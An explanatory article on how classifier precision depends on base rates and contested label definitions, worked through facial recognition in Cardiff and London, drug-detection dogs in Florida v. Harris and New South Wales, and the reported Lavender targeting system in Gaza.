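# Evaluating classifiers on contested categories when test and field base rates differ

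## How a classifier is scored and why the base rate matters

A classifier is a procedure that sorts people, objects or messages by whether they belong to a category. It can be a computer program, a questionnaire with a cut-off score or a trained dog. Police forces use classifiers to pick wanted people out of a crowd, armies to identify combatants, welfare offices to find fraudulent claims, hospitals to spot patients with sepsis, and online platforms to remove harmful posts. Somebody then acts on the result, and the harm from a mistake usually falls on the person the classifier wrongly picked out or missed.

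Makers or buyers normally test a classifier before use on a sample of examples with known answers. That sample tends to differ in two ways from the field, where the classifier will be used. First, testers fill the sample with true cases because they need many of them to measure how often the classifier catches one, while on a street or in a stream of messages, one in a thousand or fewer may be a true case. Second, testers treat the answers as settled, although informed people may disagree about who is a combatant or which posts are harmful. The arithmetic of rare cases is old and simple, but disagreement about the category is harder to handle and also makes that arithmetic unreliable.

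### The table and its measures

Any test of a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers comes down to four counts.

| | True case | Not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Base rate, or prevalence: the share of true cases in the whole group, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
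- Sensitivity, or recall: the share of true cases that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- False positive rate: the share of non-cases that the classifier wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN). Specificity is one minus this.
- Precision, or positive predictive value: the share of flagged items that are true cases, TP / (TP + FP).
- False discovery rate: the share of flagged items that are not true cases, FP / (TP + FP), which is one minus precision.

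Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so the number of people in the other column doesn't affect them. Precision and the false discovery rate are calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so they change with the ratio of cases to non-cases.

The size of that movement follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate b, and a classifier with sensitivity s and false positive rate f. The group contains N × b true cases, of whom the classifier flags N × b × s. It contains N × (1 − b) non-cases, of whom the classifier flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the number of correctly flagged people divided by the number of all flagged people, and N cancels:

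precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If a classifier catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of non-cases, about 99% of its flags are correct when half the group are cases. When one person in a thousand is a case, about 8% are correct. This is easier to calculate with odds. The odds that a flagged person is a case equal the odds before the flag, b / (1 − b), multiplied by s / f, where b is the base rate, s is the share of cases caught, and f is the share of non-cases wrongly flagged. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds by 90, so even odds become 90 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 11.

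### Facial recognition in Cardiff and London

The formula can be applied to live facial recognition, where nobody disputes the label. A camera films passers-by, and software scores how similar each face is to each photograph on a watchlist. If a face's highest score exceeds a threshold, the system alerts an officer. A true case is a passer-by who is on the watchlist. Whether someone is the person in the photograph is a matter of fact, and an officer can usually check it by asking for identification.

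South Wales Police used facial recognition in Cardiff during the 2017 Champions League final. BBC News reported in *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* that the system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. The BBC gave the error rate as 92%, but these figures give 93.0%. About 170,000 people were in the city for the match, but that is not a count of the faces scanned.

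The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in London between September 2024 and September 2025, with ten false alerts, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts from 203 deployments over the same period.

| | Cardiff, 2017 | London, 2024–25 |
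|---|---|---|
| People or faces | about 170,000 visitors | over 3,000,000 faces |
| Alerts | 2,470 | 2,077 |
| Wrong alerts | 2,297 | 10 |
| False discovery rate | 93.0% | 0.5% |
| False positive rate | about 1.4%, if the cameras caught every visitor once | about 0.0003% |
| Correct alerts | 1 per 980 visitors | 1 per 1,450 faces |

On these figures, the Cardiff system did not flag more than 98% of the people who were not on its list, yet 93% of its alerts were wrong. Both are true because so many of the 170,000 football visitors were not on the list. Flagging a little over 1% of them produced about 2,300 false alerts, while only 173 alerts correctly identified someone on the list.

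People often confuse these two rates in public arguments about the technology. The 92% in Privacy International's *Facial recognition spreads in Wales despite 92% false positive rate* is in fact the false discovery rate. The Metropolitan Police advertises a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, but this is a rate per face and doesn't directly measure how far an officer should trust an alert. Comparing the two published numbers suggests that London did some 300,000 times better than Cardiff. On the same measures, London's share of wrong alerts was about 190 times lower than Cardiff's, and its false positive rate was about 4,000 times lower.

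The difference came from the false positive rate, not the base rate. Correct alerts were, if anything, slightly rarer in London, so unless the Cardiff cameras missed far fewer listed people, both crowds held roughly the same proportion of them. South Wales Police, quoted by Best Practice AI, blamed "poor quality images" from agencies including Uefa. The software also improved. Earlier versions of NeoFace, made by the Japanese firm NEC, wrongly matched about one person in 1,000 in tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, Computer Weekly reported. A later version at a recommended setting wrongly matched one in 6,000 against a larger watchlist. The Metropolitan Police also had poor results at first. SW Londoner found from deployment records that 87.5% of the force's alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025.

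Two later London trials come closer to isolating the effect of the base rate. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them in 24 operations, which produced 173 arrests and one false alert, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*. British Transport Police, the railway force, began a trial at London stations in February 2026, also with NEC software, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology. By September it had scanned more than 500,000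 faces at a cost of £320,000, and Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, still counted one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

So the two trials had nearly the same false positive rate, about one in half a million. If each Croydon arrest followed a correct alert, at least 173 of the 174 alerts there were right. At the stations, as of June, the only alert was wrong. One false alert per trial is too few to estimate a rate reliably, since chance could easily have produced none or four. But even five false alerts in Croydon would have left precision above 97%, and no false positive rate could have raised precision above zero at the stations while the system found nobody. The watchlist is a likely reason it found nobody. Transport for London described the list as limited to people linked to serious and high-harm offences such as robbery, knife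 crime and sexual assault. The Metropolitan Police looks for a wider range of people: 37 of the Croydon arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

### Threshold and watchlist

The police choose two settings that affect these figures. The National Physical Laboratory measured the effect of one and estimated the effect of the other in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested software from a different firm, Corsight. The laboratory used footage from five real deployments in 2022, during which 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walked past the cameras about 4,000 times among the ordinary crowd. It ran the footage against a watchlist that included the volunteers' photographs to measure sensitivity,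 then removed those photographs and ran the footage again to measure the false positive rate.

The first three columns below give the laboratory's results, with the false positive rate scaled to a watchlist of 18,000 images. The last two give the precision calculated from those results if one person in 1,000 in the crowd is on the watchlist, and if one in 10,000 is.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
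|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 44% | 7% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 64% | 15% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 84% | 34% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 misses seven more of every hundred listed people and cuts false alerts to about a twenty-fourth. That is worthwhile if a false alert means that an officer stops a stranger, but perhaps not if the missed person is about to hurt somebody. The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the harm of each kind of error. If a force chose 50 for a crowd with one listed person in 1,000, most alerts would be correct, but about six in seven would be wrong if it kept that setting for the crowd with a smaller share of listed people.

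A longer watchlist raises the false positive rate roughly in proportion to its length, because each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble somebody on it, but sensitivity hardly changes. At threshold 55, the laboratory therefore expected one false match in 57,000 with 1,800 images, a tenth of the rate with 18,000. Shortening the list also reduces the number of true cases in the crowd. If the people removed were as likely to walk past as those kept, the base rate also falls tenfold, and precision stays at 84% in the example. A shorter list wrongly flags fewer passers-by, but it makes an alert more trustworthy only if the people kept on it are more likely to turn up than those removed.

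A limit on the false positive rate alone is therefore a weak safeguard. The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for forces in England and Wales, suggests that fewer than one unlisted person in 1,000 should trigger an alert in most operations. At a rate of one in 1,000, three million faces in London would have produced about 3,000 false alerts and some 2,070 correct ones, so an officer responding to an alert would have approached the wrong person more often than not.

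### What carries over from test to field

Predicting a classifier's performance in the field from its test results requires an assumption about how the two populations differ. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, distinguish three ways in which the population a model is used on can differ from the one it was developed on. In covariate shift, the mix of observed features changes but the relation between features and outcome stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes. In label shift, the proportion of positive cases changes, as when a hospital receives a higher proportion of sick patients than the hospital that supplied the data.

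Under pure label shift, only the base rate changes between the test and the field. True cases look the same to the classifier in both settings, and so do non-cases. It therefore flags the same share of each group, so its sensitivity and false positive rate carry over. Precision changes, and the formula gives its new value for the new base rate. Statisticians can also use the label shift assumption to rescale a classifier's scores to a new base rate.

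Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this on real data with known answers. Their detector looked for sudden moves in the price of a stock-market future and took each as a sign that the American authorities had just published economic news. Official calendars showed whether they had. The team ran the detector on three sets of dates:

- On the Federal Reserve's 140 announcement days every date was a true case, and no detection was wrong.
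- On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of them true cases, 9% of detections were wrong.
- On a broad range of weekdays, about 10% of them true cases, 81.7% of detections were wrong.

Averaging the precision on the two easy sets gives an estimate of 95.5% for the third. The formula gives 17.7%, and the actual precision was 18.3%.

The fit is this close partly because Huang and colleagues entered each set's own sensitivity in the formula. The detector caught 90% of the Federal Reserve's announcements but only about two thirds of the true cases among the weekdays. With 90% in the formula, the prediction for the weekdays would have been about 23%, which is still off by a quarter but far better than 95.5%. The Federal Reserve dates also can't be used to measure the false positive rate, because they include no negative cases to flag wrongly.

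The assumption can fail when non-cases are harder to tell from cases in the field than in the test. The false positive rate of facial recognition is an average over everyone who walks past, and the National Physical Laboratory found large differences between groups. At threshold 45, against a very large list of 180,000 images, the software wrongly matched Black women on 5.0% of passes, white men on 0.2% and white women on none. The same system will therefore have a different overall rate on a street with a different mix of people. At threshold 55 the differences were not statistically significant, but the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts, from three volunteers, which could hardly have revealed a difference. BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25 were Black. The police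 force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

People also change their behavior to avoid recognition. The volunteers had agreed to take part, were told not to look down at their phones, and walked past on the day they posed for their watchlist photographs. A wanted man may have an old photograph and a reason to cover his face. The laboratory noted that some people avoid showing their faces, by accident or on purpose, but did not account for them. British Transport Police announced the dates and places of its deployments in advance, so anyone on its list could use another station. It is hard for the police to tell whether people are covering their faces, which lowers sensitivity, or staying away, which lowers the base rate, because nobody records the listed people whom the system missed.

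A test can also predict more errors than occur in the field. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs each deployment from January to mid-October, with totals of roughly 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. Most watchlists held 17,000 to 18,700 images. Scaling NEC's earlier test result to watchlists of that size gives more than a thousand false alerts. The force used a threshold of 0.64, compared with 0.6 in the test, which may explain most of the gap, but it is unclear how much is due to the crowd.

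Finally, the definition of a case can change after the test, which is a form of concept shift. If a police force adds people under court orders to a list of fugitives, an alert no longer means the same thing, even if the software and the crowd don't change.

### When the label itself is in dispute

Scoring a classifier requires a reference standard, a procedure whose result counts as the true label. In the laboratory's test, staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge at every pass, so the identity behind each face was certain. On the street, the standard is an officer's judgement, and officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25. The 2026 log separately lists about fifty alerts that the force counts as true but unconfirmed, three times the number of confirmed false alerts. If all of these were mistakes, the false discovery rate would be a little over 2% instead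 of 0.6%. That is still low, but the uncertainty about the standard is larger than the error the force reports. Labels cause further trouble when they exist only for cases somebody chose to check, especially where investigators check few people, as in welfare fraud.

When the thing of interest leaves no record, evaluators sometimes substitute a recorded event, called a proxy label. Here the obvious proxy is an arrest, which stands in for "the system found somebody the police needed to find". The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, so about 46% of the alerts were right by the proxy, compared with 99.5% by the label "on the watchlist". An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime. The force reported that of the roughly 1,400 people it had arrested using the technology by then, more than 1,000 had been charged or cautioned.

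A better record would not settle every such difference, because some categories are contested. Informed people draw the boundary of a contested category differently, so the correct label is in dispute. "A person whom the police should be looking for in a crowd" is an example. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders after alerts and found three in breach of their conditions. The force presented the operation as a success, since checking on such people is one reason they are on the list. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged over the year were not the serious wanted criminals the cameras are supposed to find. Both sides can agree on who the 30 people were and what each had done, and still disagree about how many of the alerts were right.

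Moving the boundary of a contested category changes the classifier's false positive rate as well as the base rate. Agreeing on a definition, or trying several, and then changing only the base rate in the formula therefore gives wrong answers.

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. With a sensitivity of 89% and a false positive rate of one in 5,700, the system produces 89 correct alerts and about 18 wrong ones, so precision is 84%. Now suppose a critic counts as true cases only the 40 listed people whom the police want to arrest, and not the 60 who are under supervision. The base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, and the formula gives a precision of 67% if the false positive rate is left unchanged. But that rate no longer applies. The 60 supervised people still match their watchlist photographs, so the system still flags about 53 of them, and the critic counts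 those alerts as false positives. There are now 36 correct alerts and 71 wrong ones, so precision is 33%.

If b is the base rate under the wide definition and b′ the base rate under the narrow one, and the classifier flags the disputed people as readily as the others, the new false positive rate is

f′ = ((b − b′) × s + (1 − b) × f) / (1 − b′)

In the example, the false positive rate rises from one in 5,700 to about one in 1,400. The increase comes from the term (b − b′) × s, which multiplies the disputed share of the population by the large sensitivity rather than the tiny old false positive rate. If disputed people look less like typical cases, the classifier will flag fewer of them, and its sensitivity will also differ between the narrow and wide definitions.

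Measuring the base rate requires deciding what counts as a case, so the category's boundary can't be left for later. That decision matters more when the category is rarer. In this example, the disputed group was 60 people in 100,000, too few to show up in most surveys of a crowd, but they produced three times as many disputed alerts as there were mistaken identities.

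## Drug-detection dogs: test results against field records

A drug-detection dog sniffs a car, a bag or a person and either alerts, often by sitting down, or moves on. In the United States, an alert can give police probable cause, which allows them to search a car without the driver's consent. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the dog is right. This can be estimated from training exercises, in which the testers know where the drugs are, or from records of what officers found when they searched after an alert. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court had to decide how far a judge may rely on training results without field records.

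### Two alerts on one truck

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its license plate had expired. According to the Court's opinion on FindLaw, Harris was shaking and breathing fast, had an open beer in the cup holder and refused to let Wheetley search. Wheetley then walked Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy, around the truck. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of those five drugs, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for methamphetamine, which Harris admitted to cooking at home. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again over a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but the search turned up nothing of interest.

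Harris asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The state responded with evidence of Aldo's training: a 120-hour course, a certificate that had expired the year before the stop, a refresher course, and four hours of exercises a week. In the exercises, Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles and buildings and left others empty. According to the logs, Aldo always found the drugs and earned the higher of two grades every day. Wheetley had hardly any records from the field because he wrote down only the alerts that led to arrests, and a log kept that way will show few failures however many there have been.

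The Florida Supreme Court held that the state had to produce the dog's field record as well as evidence of its training and certification. The record had to include alerts after which officers found nothing, because these might reveal a handler who cues the dog or a dog that reacts to leftover smells. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges should weigh all the circumstances instead of working through a checklist, and that a certificate or a recent success in training can be enough if the defendant doesn't dispute it.

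### Odor or drugs

Kagan gave two reasons for preferring controlled tests. If a dog fails to alert to drugs in a car, officers don't search the car and don't learn of the miss. And if they search after an alert and find nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs may be too well hidden or the dog may have smelled drugs that are no longer there. Wheetley thought Harris had left traces of methamphetamine on the door handle, and the Court found this likely.

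The point about misses is true but has little bearing on the case, because misses lower a dog's sensitivity, while a driver facing a search is affected by the dog's precision, which is calculated only from alerts.

The point about leftover smells is more important, and whether an alert counts as an error depends on the choice of label. Kagan wrote that a detection dog "recognizes an odor, not a drug," so it should alert even if the substance is gone. The Florida judges had counted such an alert as an error. If the label is odor, Aldo was probably right both times. If it is the presence of a drug he had learned to detect, he was wrong both times, as far as anyone could tell. If it is evidence of a drug crime, which is closest to the legal standard, he was right once.

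Probable cause concerns what a search is likely to turn up, so a dog that is reliable about odor gets a judge only part of the way. Assuming that a dog alerts to drugs only by their smell, the remaining step is a multiplication:

share of alerts with drugs present = share of alerts with drug odor present × share of those cases in which the drugs are still there

Better training can raise the first factor. The second depends mostly on whom the police screen and how many of those people smell of a drug they aren't carrying. Kagan wrote that the chance that the drugs were gone does not matter "in the usual case", but gave no figure for it.

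Exercises like Wheetley's can't show how a dog responds to odor that remains after drugs are gone. Each hiding place either contains drugs and their odor or is empty and clean, so the labels "drugs present" and "odor present" agree on every trial. A dog that alerts to day-old smoke would get the same score as a dog that ignores it. The exercises include the disputed cases, in which there is odor but no drugs, only if trainers deliberately contaminate some of the empty places.

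### What a training run can measure

Even if everyone accepted one label, a training run would not give the precision of an alert on the road, because the trainers set the base rate when they decide how many places to load. In 1,000 trials with half the hiding places loaded, a dog that alerts at 90% of loaded places and 10% of empty ones would give 450 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, so its precision would be 90%. At the same rates, among 1,000 people of whom one in twenty carries drugs, it would give 45 correct alerts and 95 wrong ones, and its precision would be about 32%. The training run can measure the dog's two alert rates, but calculating its precision in the field also requires an estimate of how many people there carry drugs.

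The evidence about Aldo showed even less. Always finding the hidden drugs means a sensitivity of 100%, but a dog that alerted at every car would achieve that too. Kagan's opinion mentions Aldo's grades but gives no count of his alerts at empty places. Before the Supreme Court, Harris's lawyers also asked whether the training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are. The Court refused to consider this because they had not raised it at trial. A handler who knows where the drugs are can cue the dog, which can raise its sensitivity and reduce its false alerts in an exercise, but the handler doesn't have that knowledge at the roadside.

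### Field records from New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has published the kind of record the Florida judges wanted. Its police use dogs to screen people at railway stations, in pubs and at festivals, and state law required the NSW Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, to review the first two years. The Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) counted 10,211 alerts between February 2002 and February 2004. Police searched almost everyone the dogs singled out and found drugs 2,664 times, or after 26% of alerts. The rate was similar later. InDaily's *'Obscene' number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023) reports that police made more than 94,000 searches after alerts from 2013 to June 2023 and found no drugs in nearly 71,000 of them.

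So precision is about 25% if the label is "police found drugs". Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sniffer Dog Searches Falling in NSW* calls the share where police found no drugs, 69% in 2015, the "false positive rate", but, as with the Cardiff cameras, it is the false discovery rate. The dogs' false positive rate can't be calculated from these records because the police did not count the people the dogs sniffed without signalling, though observers for the NSW Ombudsman saw many of them.

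The find rate varied by place, from 23% in licensed premises and 25% on public transport to 37% on streets and 39% at dance parties. At the Big Day Out, a two-day music festival in 2004, and on the trains serving it, police found drugs on 245 of the 414 people they searched, or 59%. Differences in base rates alone could produce this variation. The dog in the example above would have a precision of 26% if about 4% of people carried drugs, and 59% if about 14% did. But find rates also differed between dogs, from 7% to 56%. Small samples don't explain all of that difference, since one dog alerted 1,259 times and police found drugs after 12% of those alerts. Because the dogs worked in different places, the records can't be used to tell whether a low find rate was due to the dog or to how few people were carrying drugs.

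The base rate for a search is the share of people carrying drugs at the time, but both a scientist and a police command compared the first-year find rate of 27% with an unsuitable figure. The scientist told the NSW Ombudsman that 27% was not much better than chance, because surveys found that 28% of teenagers aged 14 to 19 and 36% of people in their twenties had used illicit drugs in the past year. Having used a drug in the past year is much more common than carrying one at a given moment. The police command called 27% impressive because random breath tests catch about 3% of drivers, but police may breath-test drivers at random, while a search requires reasonable suspicion of the person searched.

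Kagan's doubts about field records apply here. One handler described finding about ten grams of drugs in the bread roll of a man whom officers had already searched and cleared. So the 26% is a minimum. But for the true figure to reach half, officers would have had to miss about 2,440 people carrying drugs, in addition to the 2,664 they found.

### Counting admissions as successes

The dogs' measured accuracy on the same alerts varies widely depending on which alerts count as correct. The police put it at about 70% by also counting as correct the cases in which officers found nothing but the person offered some explanation, such as having smoked cannabis or been near people who did. The Police Association, the officers' union, counted every alert as correct unless officers found nothing and the person denied all contact with drugs.

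| What counts as a correct alert | Share of alerts, 2002–04 |
|---|---|
| Anything except an empty search and a denial | about 80%, by the Police Association's estimate |
| Police found drugs, or the person reported some contact | 70% |
| Police found drugs | 26% |
| Police found enough for the law to presume dealing | 1.4% |
| A court convicted the person of supplying drugs | 0.2% |

The last two rows matter because catching suppliers was the main purpose of the law. The convictions came to 19 in two years.

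The NSW Ombudsman objected that admissions of drug contact are poor evidence even that a person carried a drug odor. In a sample of police reports, 21% of the admissions came from people who had been, or might have been, near others smoking cannabis. The police said there was no scientific evidence that dogs alert to such people, though officers regularly told people that smoke was the likely cause. Other admissions concerned drug use weeks, months or more than a year earlier.

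There is also no comparison group, because officers questioned only people a dog had alerted to. In a crowd of people in their twenties, many of those the dogs ignored might also have reported some recent contact with drugs. Unless officers question some of them too, nobody can tell how much of the 70% is due to the dogs' ability to detect drugs rather than to how common drug contact was in the crowd.

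The disagreement about labels extended to training. The police said that handlers fed a dog only after the person confirmed having drugs, but observers saw that handlers usually fed their dogs after every alert. Some handlers had begun to withhold food when a search found nothing, and one thought this was confusing her dog. The NSW Ombudsman recommended training dogs to ignore cannabis smoke, other leftover smells and prescription medicines. The police declined, saying that dogs learn to indicate an odor and are rewarded for locating it. Neighboring Queensland decided not to train its public-screening dogs on cannabis. That avoids many fruitless searches but also gives up most finds, since 84% of the successful searches in New South Wales turned up cannabis.

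### Why the published figures differ

A second official series, the NSW Police Force's *Statistics for Searches, Detections and Admissions Following Drug Dog Indications*, is more favourable to the dogs. It covers mid-2011 to mid-2019 and gives yearly detection rates between 26.5% and 42.8%, and 33% overall. Adding admissions brings the yearly total to between 84% and 92%.

This series can't measure the same thing as the one reported in 2023. It has 24,280 drug detections in the six years from July 2013, while the other implies only 23,000 to 24,000 successful searches in the whole decade to 2023. The police series may count a search that found two drugs as two detections, but the police give no explanation.

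Such totals also depend on how searches are classified and assigned to events. In the NSW Parliament's *Responses to Supplementary Questions on Notice* (2023), the police minister corrected the number of general searches at one festival from 186 to 144 because the first count had included other types of search. In *Statistics relating to music festival searches* (2025), the NSW Police Force assigns searches to a festival partly by date and suburb, and warns of "a high likelihood of overcounting".

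The newest official figures cover only strip searches. The NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026) reports that police strip-searched 355 people after dog alerts in 2024 and found drugs on 217 (61%). In 2025 they found drugs on 132 of 213 (62%). The rate for 2014 to 2023 was 40% of 6,716 searches, according to Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025). These rates don't measure the precision of an alert, because officers choose whom to strip-search from among the people the dogs pick out. The drop in searches and the higher success rate are consistent with officers having become more selective.

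In the same data, roughly 75,800 strip searches from 2014 to 2023 did not follow an alert, and only 11% of them turned up drugs. Some of those searches may have been for weapons or other items, so the comparison with searches that followed an alert is rough, but it suggests that alerts provide some information about who is carrying drugs.

### How much an alert has to prove

Under Kagan's opinion, a defendant can still challenge a certified dog's reliability by calling expert witnesses, attacking the training standards, arguing that the officer cued the dog, or asking about its field history, which "may sometimes be relevant". Asking about field history helps little, however, if the officer has recorded only arrests. The Florida rule was also flawed, because a new dog has no field record and so could not have met it.

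In 2002–04, New South Wales police policy treated a dog's alert as sufficient ground for a search. The NSW Ombudsman disagreed, citing the low find rate. Under the current procedure, as quoted by Redfern Legal Centre, an alert alone is not reasonable grounds, and officers must also question and observe the person. InDaily reported that an official audit of festival searches still found cases in which officers appeared to have relied on the dog alone. The government has rejected a call to stop using the dogs at festivals (Law Society of NSW, 2025). In October 2026, a Greens member of parliament introduced a bill to remove them from public places, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Greens Seek to Prohibit NSW Police from Using Sniffer Dogs in Public* (2026).

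American law requires only a "fair probability" that a search will find drugs or evidence of a crime. Kagan put no number on that standard, so 32% may be enough. Aldo also sniffed the truck of a man who was already shaking and refusing a search, while the Sydney dogs sniffed whoever came off the train. If one in five drivers who behaved that way had drugs in the car, an alert from the dog in the example would be right 69% of the time. At a station where one passenger in a hundred carried drugs, it would be right 8% of the time. A judge who weighs all the circumstances can allow for this difference, which the dog's certificate would not show.

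## Lavender: scoring people in Gaza as militants

Lavender is an Israeli military computer system that reportedly scored most people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Much of what outsiders know about its use comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, the army manually checked several hundred people the system had flagged, found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and then approved sweeping use of the system in choosing whom to bomb. The army denies that it chooses targets this way.

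If the officers are right, the army sampled people whom Lavender had picked out of the real population, so the 90% already reflected how rare militants were there. In that respect it was better evidence than a dog's training record, for which the trainers set the base rate. The 90% needed no correction for the base rate as long as the threshold and the definition of a militant stayed the same, but the officers said that both changed.

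### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after staff had assembled evidence against each one. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on October 7, 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target of this kind. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the army didn't know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

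The Israeli army used Lavender to find militants. The system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system and gives examples of characteristics that could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

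Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with a legal researcher and a computer scientist, identify the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status nobody has recorded, and rates each person by resemblance to the confirmed cases. Such a score can rank people without giving the probability that any of them is a militant. If the confirmed cases are a fair sample of all militants, then for people with a given set of characteristics

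probability of being a militant = probability of being on the confirmed list / share of all militants who are on that list

The last figure depends on how many militants the army has not found, and the army doesn't know that number. The confirmed cases were probably not a fair sample, since by B.'s account the army knew little about the junior members it was looking for.

A manual check avoids this problem because it shows how many people above a given score belong to the group. Intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample about two weeks into the war. After that, the officers said, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind a flag. For suspected junior militants, officers checked only that the target was a man, since the army assumed the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. Other software, including a program named "Where's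 Daddy?", sent an alert when the person came home, and the air force bombed the house. Two officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target during the first weeks. Four said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

### The army's account and what remains unverified

In a statement to the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. A longer IDF account (2024, last updated October 2026) describes the procedure. An analyst must examine each person independently and may not rely on the database alone. An authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and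 a commander decides on each strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), also describe such tools as "a very preliminary" part of targeting.

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture. His description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army doesn't try to predict who is a militant, though the software was first used in 2021 and may not have been Lavender.

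Both accounts of human review could be true if one describes the written rules and the other describes what officers did under pressure. A former senior military official quoted by the NZ Herald said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an AI system. A commander reading such a report could not have known how much checking a name had received.

There is little independent confirmation of the reporting on Lavender. The Guardian published a report, but The Conversation notes that it used the same sources. Those sources also differ. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, and another said that the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks later, when its brigades entered Gaza. So 37,000 is the number of people Lavender marked, and it is unclear how many of them the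 army attacked.

More witnesses have since come forward in the film *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), which is built on the testimony of people who took part in the killing. It features 24 intelligence officers and soldiers, according to Screen Daily, but one of its two directors is the journalist who wrote the 2024 report. The army firmly rejects the film's claim that it approved strikes it expected to kill hundreds of people, the Israeli news site ynet reported (Ben Kimon, 2026, *The technology at the center of the Naza storm*).

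An internal army database implies that at least 83% of the Palestinians killed in Gaza were civilians, according to AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, which republished an investigation by +972, Local Call and the Guardian. The army confirmed that the database exists. The 83% figure can't be used to estimate Lavender's precision. One officer described a typical strike as killing one Hamas member and ten other people in the house. About 91% of the dead in such strikes would be civilians even if Lavender never flagged the wrong person.

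Neither the officers' accounts nor the army's two statements give the exact size of the sample, the threshold at the time, or the evidence the checkers used. The calculations below take the officers' figures as given.

### What the sample measured

If 90% of the 37,000 flagged people were affiliated with Hamas, the other 3,700 were not, which is a false discovery rate of 10%. The false positive rate is far lower. If we assume that Gaza had 40,000 militants, the rest of the population was about 2.26 million, and 3,700 is 0.16% of that. A defender of the system could truthfully say that it wrongly flagged about one civilian in 600, while a critic could say that one in ten people on the list didn't belong there.

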